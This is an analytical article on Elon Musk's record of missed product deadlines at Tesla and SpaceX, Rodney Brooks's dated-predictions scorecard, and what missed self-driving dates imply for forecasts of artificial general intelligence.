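# "Elon time": what tech leaders' missed deadlines say about AI forecasts

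## What "Elon time" means and how often Musk's dates are missed

"Elon time" is slang for the over-optimistic dates that Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announces for new products, and for the habit of mentally adding time to them. The best-known examples are self-driving cars and flights to Mars. Musk's record of missed dates now also comes up in the debate over how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. Musk and several heads of AI companies have given dates in the near future for it. Critics such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reply that technology leaders have been confidently wrong about dates before. Judging that reply requires knowing how bad the record is, which depends a good deal on how one counts.

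At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on June 5, 2018, when production of the Model 3 sedan was running late, Galileo Russell, a shareholder with a YouTube channel, asked Musk whether to "keep discounting things on Elon time". "I think I do have an issue with time," Musk answered, and he advised the audience to "put some sandbag on future dates", meaning to pad them. Wieczner (2018), in *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla’s Model 3 Production Delays*, reported that Musk still made at least 30 predictions about the timing of Tesla products in that meeting. In his defence, Musk said, "It pretty much always happens, but not exactly on the time frame."

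Russell used the phrase without explaining it, so it was probably already familiar to people who followed Tesla. In 2019 Maikel Mertens, a Tesla owner in the Netherlands, created a parody website called the Elon Time Converter, which might turn a promised six months into two years. By December 2022 close observers of Musk's companies were talking of "Elon Standard Time", according to Fox Business' *Twitter, Tesla, Neuralink, SpaceX*.

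### How to measure a late date

Musk's lateness is an extreme case of people's common tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. They argued that planners take an inside view, in which they list the steps, estimate each one and add up the estimates, and so assume that nothing unplanned will go wrong. Planners who take the outside view ignore the steps and look at how long comparable projects took. Those projects are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their outcomes can be used to predict it. Most of the later disagreement about AI is over which cases belong in the class.

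New Space Economy (2026), a trade site, applied the method to SpaceX and used a measure that is handy for any announced date. Call the time between the announcement and the promised date the announced lead. Then

$$\text{slip ratio} = \frac{\text{time from announcement to arrival}}{\text{announced lead}}$$

The slip ratio is the time a goal took divided by the time promised, so a ratio of 1 is on time and 3 is three times as long as promised. SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket in 2011, planned the first launch for 2013, and flew it in February 2018, a slip ratio of about 3.1. If the date has passed and the goal still hasn't been met, it is an open miss, and we know only that its ratio is higher than the time elapsed so far divided by the time promised. Open misses have to stay in the data because leaving them out would remove the worst delays from the average.

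The ratio can mislead when the lead is short, so it helps to look at the delay in months as well. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, promised its Grok 3 model for the end of 2024 and released it in February 2025. The ratio is 2.2, but the delay was only two months.

For seven pieces of new SpaceX flight hardware that eventually arrived, New Space Economy found a median ratio of 3.1 and a median delay of about 35 months. It also compared eight flight-hardware milestones by who had announced the date. The median ratio was 2.74 for Musk's four personal predictions and 2.80 for the four dates from official SpaceX or NASA guidance, which suggests that the delays are typical of rocket development rather than particular to Musk. But the groups are small, and they are hardly independent, because Musk runs the company that issued much of the official guidance. They did differ in one way, since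 the five targets that SpaceX abandoned or left far overdue were all Musk's own, and all concerned Mars.

New Space Economy also lists one project that came in early, the Colossus computing cluster, which xAI built in 122 days. The site gives it a ratio of 0.17, but this compares the build time with an industry norm of 24 months rather than a date Musk had announced, so it shows that xAI built quickly but doesn't measure the accuracy of Musk's forecasts.

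### Targets, forecasts and puffery

A target is a date set to push people to work faster, while a forecast is the date the speaker expects. Setting targets that are mostly missed may be a sensible way to run a company. But if someone misses most of their forecasts, always in the same direction, the forecasts are biased and listeners should adjust for that.

Musk's supporters defend the dates as targets. They credit the pressure with achievements such as landing rockets, Fox Business reported. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has made a similar case: "We fail on timeline, but that feels like the right fail to make." But in 2018 Musk described his dates as forecasts, or at least as best cases presented as forecasts. "I kind of say when I think it can occur," he told shareholders, adding that he was typically optimistic.

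The courts have mostly applied the distinction in Tesla's favour. When investors sued over missed Model 3 production goals, a federal judge dismissed the case. The judge noted that Musk had qualified the projections, and wrote that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve their targets". Another group sued in February 2023 over Musk's timelines for self-driving cars. In September 2024 a judge in California dismissed that suit too, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were corporate puffery, the legal term for optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The judge allowed the investors to file again.

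This is an odd vindication, because the defence succeeded on the ground that nobody should have taken the statements as firm commitments, which is more or less what Russell had asked in 2018. The ruling also leaves open whether Musk believed the dates, though he sounded very much as if he believed some of them. In February 2019 he said that Tesla's driving software would be "feature complete" within the year, able to take a passenger from a parking lot to the destination without intervention, and added, "That is not a question mark."

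### Six hundred and two goals

The largest tally comes from The New York Times, which published "Elon Musk Laid Out 602 Goals. We Counted How Many He Hit." in June 2026. Its reporters went through more than 69,000 of Musk's social media posts and public remarks from the previous 15 years and picked out 602 business goals with a future deadline, roughly one for every 115 posts or remarks. The goals cover Tesla, SpaceX, X, xAI, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported the results:

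| Outcome | Share of the 602 goals |
|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% |
| Late or never met | 35% |
| Impossible to verify | 33% |
| Not yet due | 13% |

The 19% that made the headlines is the wrong number for judging Musk's accuracy, because it is a share of all his goals, including those that aren't due yet and those nobody can check. Only 54% of the goals have a known outcome, and Musk met about 35% of those on time (19 out of every 54).

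Musk's on-time rate among goals already due could be anywhere from 22% (19 out of 87), if he met none of the unverifiable third on time, to 60% (52 out of 87), if he met all of them. The true rate is probably in the lower half of that range, because companies tend to publicise the promises they keep and say little about those they miss. Some of the unverifiable goals, however, were too vague to measure, so further checking would not settle them.

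"Late or never met" is also a broad category, covering both products that shipped a week late and products that never shipped. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's Missed Goal Habit Is Only Getting Worse* gives a finer breakdown for SpaceX from the same count. Of roughly 150 goals, SpaceX completed about 32% within a year of the target date and about 19% more than a year late or not at all.

The investment-research firm PitchBook found a worse record than the Times did, using a shorter list. Its *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026) tracked 51 SpaceX commitments and found that the company had delivered 66% of them, but only 17% on time, with an average slip of 2.2 years. The difference in lists could explain the gap, since the Times drew on posts and casual remarks, which must include many small, near-term promises, and PitchBook's list may hold more of the big ones. Still, "it pretty much always happens"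 is an overstatement when only about two thirds of the commitments PitchBook tracked had been met, though some of the rest may still be.

Reports on the Times count suggest that Musk's record has got worse. He completed nearly three quarters of the goals he announced in 2015, but met fewer than half of his 2020 goals on schedule. The samples are small, however. *馬斯克602項目標承諾 紐時分析僅19％準時達成* (魏, 2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times, gives 13 goals for 2015 and 27 for 2020, so the comparison is between nine or ten successes and at most 13. "Completed" may also be a looser test than "on schedule". The yearly totals are better evidence of a decline. The data-visualisation site FlowingData pointed out that Musk has made more and more promises, while the number fulfilled each year has barely changed over the past five years.

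Such tallies can also count the same mistake many times. More than 60 of the 602 goals concern self-driving and robotaxis, according to The Daily Beast, and these are not 60 separate tests of Musk's judgement. Someone who says "next year" every year about a project that takes ten years will collect nine misses from one underlying mistake. The number of misses then mainly reflects how long the project took and how often the speaker talked about it. The repetition does show a failure to learn, however, since each missed date was a chance to allow more time in the next forecast.

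### The self-driving dates

Tesla sells driving software called Full Self-Driving (FSD). With "supervised" FSD, a person must watch the road; with "unsupervised" FSD, nobody in the car has to. Tesla taxis first carried riders without a safety monitor on board on January 22, 2026, in Austin, Texas. We can compare a decade of statements against that date, though doing so is generous because most of the statements below promised far more than a few driverless cars in one city.

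| Date | Musk's prediction | Announced lead (months) | Months until first unsupervised rides | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | By 2023, a car in which one could "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 110 | 135 | 1.2 |
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | 24 | 121 | 5.0 |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | 15 | 81 | 5.4 |
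| July 2020 | "basic functionality for level five autonomy complete this year" | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | 5.5 | 30 | 5.5 |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

(Level five is the top grade on the engineers' scale of automation: a car that can drive anywhere, in any conditions, without a person.)

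The oldest date in the table is the most accurate. In 2014 Musk allowed nine years and was off by about two. Fourteen months later he allowed only two years, and from then until 2023 his dates for full autonomy were never more than about three years away. In June 2016 he called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem". That October he announced a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York, "without the need for a single touch", by the end of 2017. The drive did not happen by then.

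The ratios range from 1.2 to 11 for one speaker and one technology, so no fixed multiplier would have corrected Musk's dates. Tripling each predicted wait would have put driverless Teslas around the end of 2021 based on his 2015 statement, and in the 2040s based on his 2014 statement. Musk deserves little credit for the improvement at the bottom of the table, because the technology was close by 2025 and anyone who kept naming near dates was bound to be nearly right eventually. In September 2025 he wrote that there "should be no safety driver by end of year", and the first rides without one followed three weeks into January.

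Musk sounded certain in 2019, but by July 2023 he was saying, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Some of his narrow, near-term dates held. In June 2025 he said a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on June 28, and one did so a day early. Production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began in April 2026, as he had said in January it would. *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that early output would be "agonizingly slow".

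### One promise worked through

Critics most readily quote the promise Musk made on April 22, 2019. He told investors to expect more than a million robotaxis in "maybe a year and three months, but next year for sure"; fifteen months from then was July 2020. He allowed that regulators would not approve the robotaxis everywhere. Whether he kept the promise depends heavily on what counts as their arrival.

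If the promise was that Tesla would run taxis with nobody supervising from inside, Tesla took 81 months to offer the first such rides, 5.4 times the promised 15 months. Under the looser deadline, the end of 2020, the promised time is about 20 months and the ratio falls to 4. Another possible endpoint is when driverless operation became the norm. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that Austin's fleet as a whole seemed to reach that point only in August 2026, after 88 months, which is 5.9 times the 15-month promise.

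The promised million, however, remains an open miss, with a slip ratio of at least 6.1 in early December 2026 and rising. On December 4 the Texas register of automated vehicles held 1,958 Teslas, about one for every 500 promised. The register leaves out Tesla's cars in Florida, but it includes cars that may not be in service. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cautioned that registration does not mean a vehicle has begun carrying passengers.

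The fleet is growing quickly, from about 420 vehicles in Texas at the start of September, but it would have to double nine more times to reach a million. Musk originally planned to reach that number through software, with ordinary owners lending their cars to the network. In July 2025 he said owners would "confidently" be able to do so in 2026, but in October 2026 Tesla was promising it for 2027. Tesla could also build the taxis itself, and it plans a plant near Berlin that could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, IT之家 reported. If reaching a million depended on that plant, the slip ratio would be about 8 even if the plant opened on schedule.

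### What has arrived

As of early December 2026, Tesla runs a driverless taxi service that carries paying passengers, with no supervisor in the car, in parts of eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The service has run around the clock in all eight since November 12. By October the cars had covered more than 3.3 million miles unsupervised. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver, and as of July 2026 the software Tesla sells to ordinary owners still required supervision.

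Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, offered driverless taxis before Tesla did and runs them at a larger scale. Waymo said in October 2026 that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and Alphabet's chief executive said it operated in 15 major American cities. Driverless taxis are therefore further along than Tesla's record alone would suggest, so Musk's missed dates can mislead people about the technology as a whole.

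Musk's latest big deadline is the end of this month. In January 2026 he said that, if regulators agreed, fully autonomous Teslas would probably be driving in 25% to 50% of the United States by the end of the year. Tesla's eight service areas cover a total of about 1,600 square miles, and even covering all of Texas and Florida would reach only about a sixth of the country's people.

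## Rodney Brooks's predictions scorecard and the dates for Mars

Musk's misses are harder to excuse if someone else did better at the time, and Rodney Brooks has a fair claim to have done so. Brooks, a roboticist, ran the AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and now works at Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

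*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) opens with the remark that people underestimate how long the world takes to adopt a technology after someone has shown that it works. Brooks later explained that he wanted to "inject some reality into what I saw as irrational exuberance" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He made several of the predictions in response to specific announcements by Musk.

### How the scoring works

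Brooks uses three labels. NET 2028 ("no earlier than") means something will not happen before 2028, and BY 2028 means it will have happened by that year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which give the range of years in which he expects the event.

As the dates pass, Brooks colours them green if he was right, tomato red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that look like what he said would take much longer but that, in his view, aren't what the companies promised (Brooks, 2025). Most are driverless cars that get help from people out of sight.

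By the summer of 2026 few dates were coming due, and in July Brooks retired the long tables but kept the annual review. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) also settles seven predictions early, all with dates from 2026 to 2028. He marks six of them, all "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, as right. He admits that the seventh, more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, was too optimistic. Nineteen predictions remain, five of them marked "not in my lifetime" (NIML).

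The tables contain 36 NET dates and only ten BYs, and a NET counts as right even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction is marked green, although he now calls it "probably wildly optimistic". In one of the first scorecards, he had already written that he might use a lighter blue for NETs that had turned green but still hadn't happened years later.

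This weakness matters less than it seems for the way critics use the scorecard. If Musk says 2022 and Brooks says NET 2026, what happens in the years between shows which of them was right, and Brooks doesn't need to know the true date. But someone who had written NET 2050 beside everything would have scored nearly as well. The greens are good evidence that the promoters' dates were too early, but little evidence of how late the technology will be, which anyone trying to correct those dates wants to know.

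### Twenty executives

Brooks regularly reprints a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, the earliest in 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that none of the 18 came true on time or has come true since.

It is fairly safe to say that the executives missed their dates under any definition of a self-driving car. According to Brooks, Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major American city, San Francisco, and in 2017 people mostly imagined a self-driving car that a family could buy. Whether all 18 predictions are still unmet depends on whether cars that rely on remote operators count as self-driving.

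Engineers call a car "level four" if it can drive itself within a set area and in suitable weather without a person ever having to take over. Waymo's cars come close to this, but when one is stuck it can ask a remote worker for advice. The worker doesn't steer, but might tell the car to go around a truck that isn't going to move. Brooks says such requests are believed to happen every few miles, and he refuses to call a car that needs this help self-driving. By that standard, none of the executives' predictions has come true. By a looser one, at least some have probably come true late. For example, Jaguar Land Rover promised fully autonomous cars by 2024. By May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in its driverless fleet, though they ran on Waymo's technology and with Waymo's staff standing by.

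Brooks's strictness got some support on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that replies came late, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The people who answer these requests also cost money, and taxis without labour costs were a large part of the original promise.

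His critics also have a point. In calvinfo's Hacker News thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and cited California figures showing that Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. That figure doesn't contradict Brooks's "every few miles", because a disengagement means that the self-driving system stopped driving, whereas a car that asks for advice keeps driving itself. Still, a driverless taxi that sometimes needs advice is most of what passengers expected. "None, even late" is too harsh a verdict on the technology, though it may be a fair one on the promises.

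Like Musk's repeated promises, the 18 misses largely reflect one mistake, because the executives worked in the same industry and made their predictions during the same boom.

### The taxi Brooks didn't expect until 2032

The rule about remote operators also works in Brooks's favour. In 2018 he predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a limited part of one major city, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his date. He did not colour the prediction red, because people help the cars and Waymo often chooses the stopping place.

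A reader in another Hacker News thread, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), complained that the standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did could meet it. Another said that a credible scorecard belongs on a third-party forecasting site such as Metaculus. Brooks answers that his predictions were about what the companies were promising at the time. People may be happy with what they got, he writes in the July post, but it isn't what anyone had promised them. He adds that his own company's robots work without remote operators.

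He does at least apply the same test to himself and to the executives. But he introduced the new category seven years into the exercise, just as his worst miss was becoming clear, and an independent judge might not have allowed it. He is also less strict elsewhere. In 2018 he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning", and that the key paper was already out. Brooks counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits that he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the year. The prediction was bold, and the paper behind those models had indeed appeared in June 2017. But language models are a form of deep learning, as his own account of how they work makes clear, so the prediction would fail if he judged it as strictly as he judges Waymo.

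In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the taxi rule for a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts services with remote help, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He marked the prediction as right 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to quintuple in a year to reach 50. Those figures were out of date by October, when Alphabet's chief executive was counting 15 major cities. If those cities are on Brooks's list, Waymo needs to grow by a factor of 3.3 in 2027, after tripling in 2026. The prediction will probably still hold.

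### Musk's dates for Mars

Brooks explicitly discounted Musk's date for landing cargo on Mars by doubling the wait. The table lists Musk's successive dates, the first five of which come from New Space Economy.

| Announced | Goal | Promised for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Dragon capsule on Mars, no crew | 2018 | SpaceX cancelled it in 2017 |
| 2016 | People on Mars | 2024 | Open miss |
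| 2017 | Starship with cargo | 2022 | Never flew |
| 2020 | Starship, no crew | 2024 | Never flew |
| 2024–25 | Starship, no crew | End of 2026 | SpaceX put the Moon first |
| July 2026 | People on Mars | 2031–2033 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Starship, no crew | Late 2031–2032 | Not yet due |

Starship is the giant reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars. In 2017 Musk was "fairly confident" that it would be ready to launch in about five years, according to Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan*. In December 2026 Musk told the podcaster Tim Pool that he hoped to land it on Mars in five to six years, without a crew for safety, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). By Musk's own dates, the goal is no closer than it was nine years earlier.

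The rocket itself has made progress. It reached orbit for the first time on September 28, 2026 and released a batch of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, though SpaceX cut the flight short for safety, as Scripps News reported in *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). But two weeks later Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, wrote that it still had "major capabilities to demonstrate" before full missions to the Moon or Mars. Ships bound for either must first take on fuel from several tankers in Earth orbit. Nobody had ever transferred propellant in orbit, as far as Musk knew, when he discussed the plan in August 2025. SpaceX then aimed to show it in 2026, according to Wall, in *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?*

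In February 2026, Musk began prioritizing the Moon over Mars. He argued that SpaceX could perhaps build a city on the Moon in under ten years, while one on Mars would take more than 20. Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was aiming to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon in March 2027. By December, ten months after the change in priorities, Musk expected that landing in late 2028, about 20 months later than the original target.

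Musk's latest dates are also hard to reconcile. In July he predicted that people would go to Mars in five to seven years, as Jin (2026) reported in *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*. The planets line up for the trip only about every 26 months, so a crew that waited to see how the first Starship landed could hardly leave before 2033, at the end of that range.

On January 1, 2018, Musk's target of sending cargo to Mars in 2022 was four years away. Brooks added another four years and predicted that it would happen no earlier than 2026. He was technically right, and he marked the prediction green, for correct, as soon as 2026 began. But Brooks says that he was "way too optimistic" and had fallen for the hype even while doubling the wait. He now doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040 and expects no settlement before 2050.

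If Musk's December date holds, the first Starship will land on Mars 14 or 15 years after his 2017 announcement instead of five, a slip ratio of nearly 3. Tripling his original estimate would then have been about right, but applying the same factor to the new date would move the landing to the 2040s. A multiplier can correct forecasts that are too optimistic by a steady proportion, but Musk's Mars dates look more like a hope he restates every few years, which a multiplier can't turn into a forecast.

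### Is it Musk, or is it rockets?

New Space Economy recommends the same factor of three for SpaceX's new flight hardware. It also finds that, except for Mars, Musk's own dates slip no more than official ones. That would mean "Elon time" mostly reflects delays common to rocket development, but the finding depends on one wrong date.

The site lists Starship's "first orbital flight" as achieved on April 20, 2023. That test did not reach orbit, and no Starship did until September 2026. With the correct date, the slip ratio for this milestone rises from 2.1 to about 4.4, and the median for Musk's four personal predictions rises from 2.74, just below the official median of 2.80, to about 3.5. The site also uses the date of the first attempt for Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, which flew in 2006 but reached orbit only in 2008. Correcting that date too increases the worst official delay but does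 not change the official median.

So Musk's own dates may well be worse than his company's. With only four cases on each side, changing one date can create or remove the gap, so neither version deserves much weight. The median for all seven pieces of new hardware is more robust, moving only from 3.1 to 3.2. The site's author had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, do the research and write the drafts, which is another reason to check the site's dates before using them.

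Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has been optimistic too. In November 2024 she said she would not be surprised by 400 Starship launches in the next four years. A year later, by Brooks's count, Starship had made no orbital launches, so SpaceX was still 400 short of that number.

Other organisations' space projects also run late. New Space Economy compared SpaceX with five similar projects, including NASA's SLS Moon rocket, Europe's Ariane 6 and Boeing's Starliner capsule. Their builders made more cautious promises than SpaceX and had a lower median slip ratio, about 2.3, but their median delay was longer, at about 60 months against 35 for SpaceX's new hardware.

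The site advises looking for a contract or clear demand to tell a late project from one that will never arrive. All eight flight-hardware goals that it counts as having one or the other eventually flew, and none of the five Mars goals did. This comparison is partly circular, because the eight are the flight milestones that SpaceX had achieved. The site also leaves out a case in Brooks's tables that doesn't fit this advice. In 2017 a billionaire paid a large deposit for a trip around the Moon, which SpaceX planned for 2018. The customer cancelled in 2024.

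### Where Brooks was too pessimistic

Brooks was too optimistic in most of the errors he admits, which supports his general view that technology spreads slowly. But he has twice underestimated Musk's companies.

Brooks made no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, and he says its growth is what he most clearly failed to foresee. The rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years and had flown 582 times by the end of 2025, with one failed booster. It was already working when he wrote his list, so his rule about the slow path from demonstration to wide use applied to it only weakly. A sceptic can be right about inventions that don't work yet and still badly misjudge how fast a working one will grow.

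More recently, on January 1, 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis "are not on a path to becoming a real service", and that cars without a steering wheel were years from realistic deployment. Tesla gave its first unsupervised rides three weeks later, and in April it began production of the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel. In his July post, Brooks still described Tesla's taxis as all having a human driver inside or in a chase car behind.

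Brooks's formal prediction may still prove right. He predicted that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States by 2036 and that "no one else matters". Tesla's service is still much smaller than Waymo's. Even so, he seems to have discounted Musk's dates so heavily that he missed the year in which one of them was nearly right, an easy mistake after Musk had said "next year" for a decade.

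### Whose dates Brooks trusts

Brooks discounts some companies' promises less than others. Waymo had opened in both of the cities it promised for 2025, and in January 2026 he thought it had a good chance of adding the five it had promised for that year, given its "track record of meeting their promises". Waymo passed that goal by October.

He also trusted Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, calling it "quite careful with forward projections" and likely to come close to its promises. He expected a jump in its suborbital tourist flights in 2026, but at the end of January the company paused them for two years to concentrate on landing people on the Moon. Blue Origin had also announced in 2016 that its large rocket, New Glenn, would fly in 2020. It first flew in January 2025, a slip ratio of 2.3.

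Brooks blames the pause on a change at NASA, where a new administrator let Blue Origin compete with SpaceX to land the next astronauts. "External events happen all the time," he writes, adding that they usually cause delay. This is a good reason to take the outside view of careful companies as well as boastful ones. Blue Origin had given no firm date for its planned weekly flights, so it did not strictly break a promise, but Brooks's own forecast for 2026 failed within a month.

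## The argument from missed self-driving dates to distant AGI

In May 2019, sixteen months after publishing his predictions, Brooks argued from the trouble with self-driving cars that AGI is distant. His argument depends on how hard driving is, regardless of who made the promises. Marcus has instead used the missed dates as evidence that Musk is a poor forecaster. People often conflate the two arguments, but either can fail even if the other holds.

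### Driving as a lower bound

When Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, Brooks replied on Twitter that the number of Tesla taxis running without a safety driver at the end of that year would be zero. He was right. Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, went a good deal further, in three steps:

1. An AGI with human-level abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. AGI therefore can't arrive before a machine that drives that well. Driving is a "lower bound" on AGI and, Brooks believes, a very low one.
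3. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project before it became Waymo and then ran the start-up Aurora, put driverless cars 30 to 50 years away.

So AGI would come no earlier than 2049 to 2069. Urmson was a good source for Brooks to cite because he was selling self-driving cars, and someone who admits that his own product will be slow to arrive is more believable than someone who promises it next year. Urmson had also been optimistic earlier, hoping that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence.

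If AGI includes driving, the first two steps are valid, and they amount to an inequality:

$$P(\text{AGI by year } t) \le P(\text{human-level driving by year } t)$$

But adjusting either forecast can satisfy the inequality. Brooks held the driving forecast fixed and lowered the chance of early AGI. Someone with separate reasons to expect AGI by 2035 could just as consistently raise the chance of early self-driving, because a general AI might solve the problem the car companies couldn't. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how confident one is in the self-driving date.

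Brooks also drew a stronger conclusion than the bound supports. In a book by Martin Ford, 18 AI experts gave dates for AGI that averaged 2099. Brooks, one of the 18, had answered 2200 and later wished he had said 2300. He called the experts' dates "wildly optimistic" on average. But 2099 is 30 years after the end of Urmson's range, so it doesn't conflict with the bound. Brooks's conclusion depends on the further claim that driving is among the easier things an AGI must do.

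That was a natural assumption in 2019, since most adults can learn to drive and very few can do research mathematics, but it now looks wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No car can yet drive everywhere a person can. Home robots are even further behind, and in September Brooks told Marcus that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a human.

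Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Seeing and moving, which people find easy, are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. If driving is one of the last human skills that machines master, AGI could arrive at the same time or soon after.

### First use or full spread

Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years is also a problem for the argument. Readers of Brooks's essay quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then a gradual phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks told one reader, "You are mining words to find a story that is not in them." He argued that the early services would run in limited areas, while the 30 to 50 years referred to level five, a car that can drive anywhere.

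Urmson's interview with Slate the following month supports the readers. He expected driverless cars in a handful of cities and towns in about five to ten years, but said it would take 30 to 50 years "until they're everywhere", according to the extract in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* He had also separated the two dates in January 2015, when he expected members of the public to be using test cars on public roads in two to five years but wouldn't give a date for mass use, Claims Journal (2015) reported.

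Urmson's dates for first use were fairly accurate. In 2019 he told Slate that there would be "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years, and Waymo's driverless fleet was in that range about a year after the deadline. The fleet has since spread well beyond a handful of cities. Another of his forecasts that year, tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, was much too high.

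The date when self-driving cars are in universal use can't serve as a lower bound on when AGI arrives. An AGI would have to be able to drive a car, but it wouldn't have to replace every car on the road, win over every regulator or make a profit. This is a strange mistake for Brooks to make, because his main theme is that wide use comes long after a working demonstration.

A weaker form of his level-five argument still holds. Waymo gives half a million paid rides a week, but only within chosen areas and with remote workers on call. If an AGI must be able to drive anywhere without help, nobody has built one. This is true whether or not Urmson's forecast is right, but it doesn't help us estimate how many years remain.

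### Does an AGI have to drive?

One way to escape the bound is to define AGI without physical skills. Musk's claim of August 2026, for example, covers only work that "doesn't require shaping atoms". But driving is hard for computers because of the mental work involved. A computer can easily turn a steering wheel and press a brake, and the difficulty is in working out what is happening on the road in time to act. If AGI has to do *all* the mental work people can do, the definition should include driving, but if it only has to do *most* of that work, driving can be left out.

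Brooks's first step holds under the strict definition, but that definition weakens his conclusion that AGI's promises and dangers were too remote to discuss sensibly. An AI that can't drive through a snowstorm might still do most scientific research, write most software and help people attack computer systems. It wouldn't meet the strict definition, but it would still bring many of the consequences people have in mind when they ask about AGI.

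### Marcus's letter and the bets Musk ignored

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus began his reply, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, with the missed self-driving dates and called Musk's record "spotty".

Three technical points follow. AI systems learn common situations from huge amounts of data and do badly in rare ones, which Marcus calls edge cases or outliers. Intelligence has many parts, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, handled only some of them well. Engineers also had no reliable method for building complex cognitive systems, so that fixing one fault often created another. The fifth point is that "AGI" is too vague to bet on, and Marcus proposed five tests that he thought AI would still fail in 2029:

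- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description;
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI passed at least three. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to pass them. He had initially offered $100,000, and within days of that offer the writer Vivek Wadhwa and others had raised the pool to $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were hunches. Musk did not respond.

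In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not be. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* reports that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk ignored both offers.

Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he didn't believe the date. Even $10 million is little money to him, and accepting would have given his critics publicity. The terms also favored Marcus, who wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." As Marcus understood the claim, he needed to find only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't.

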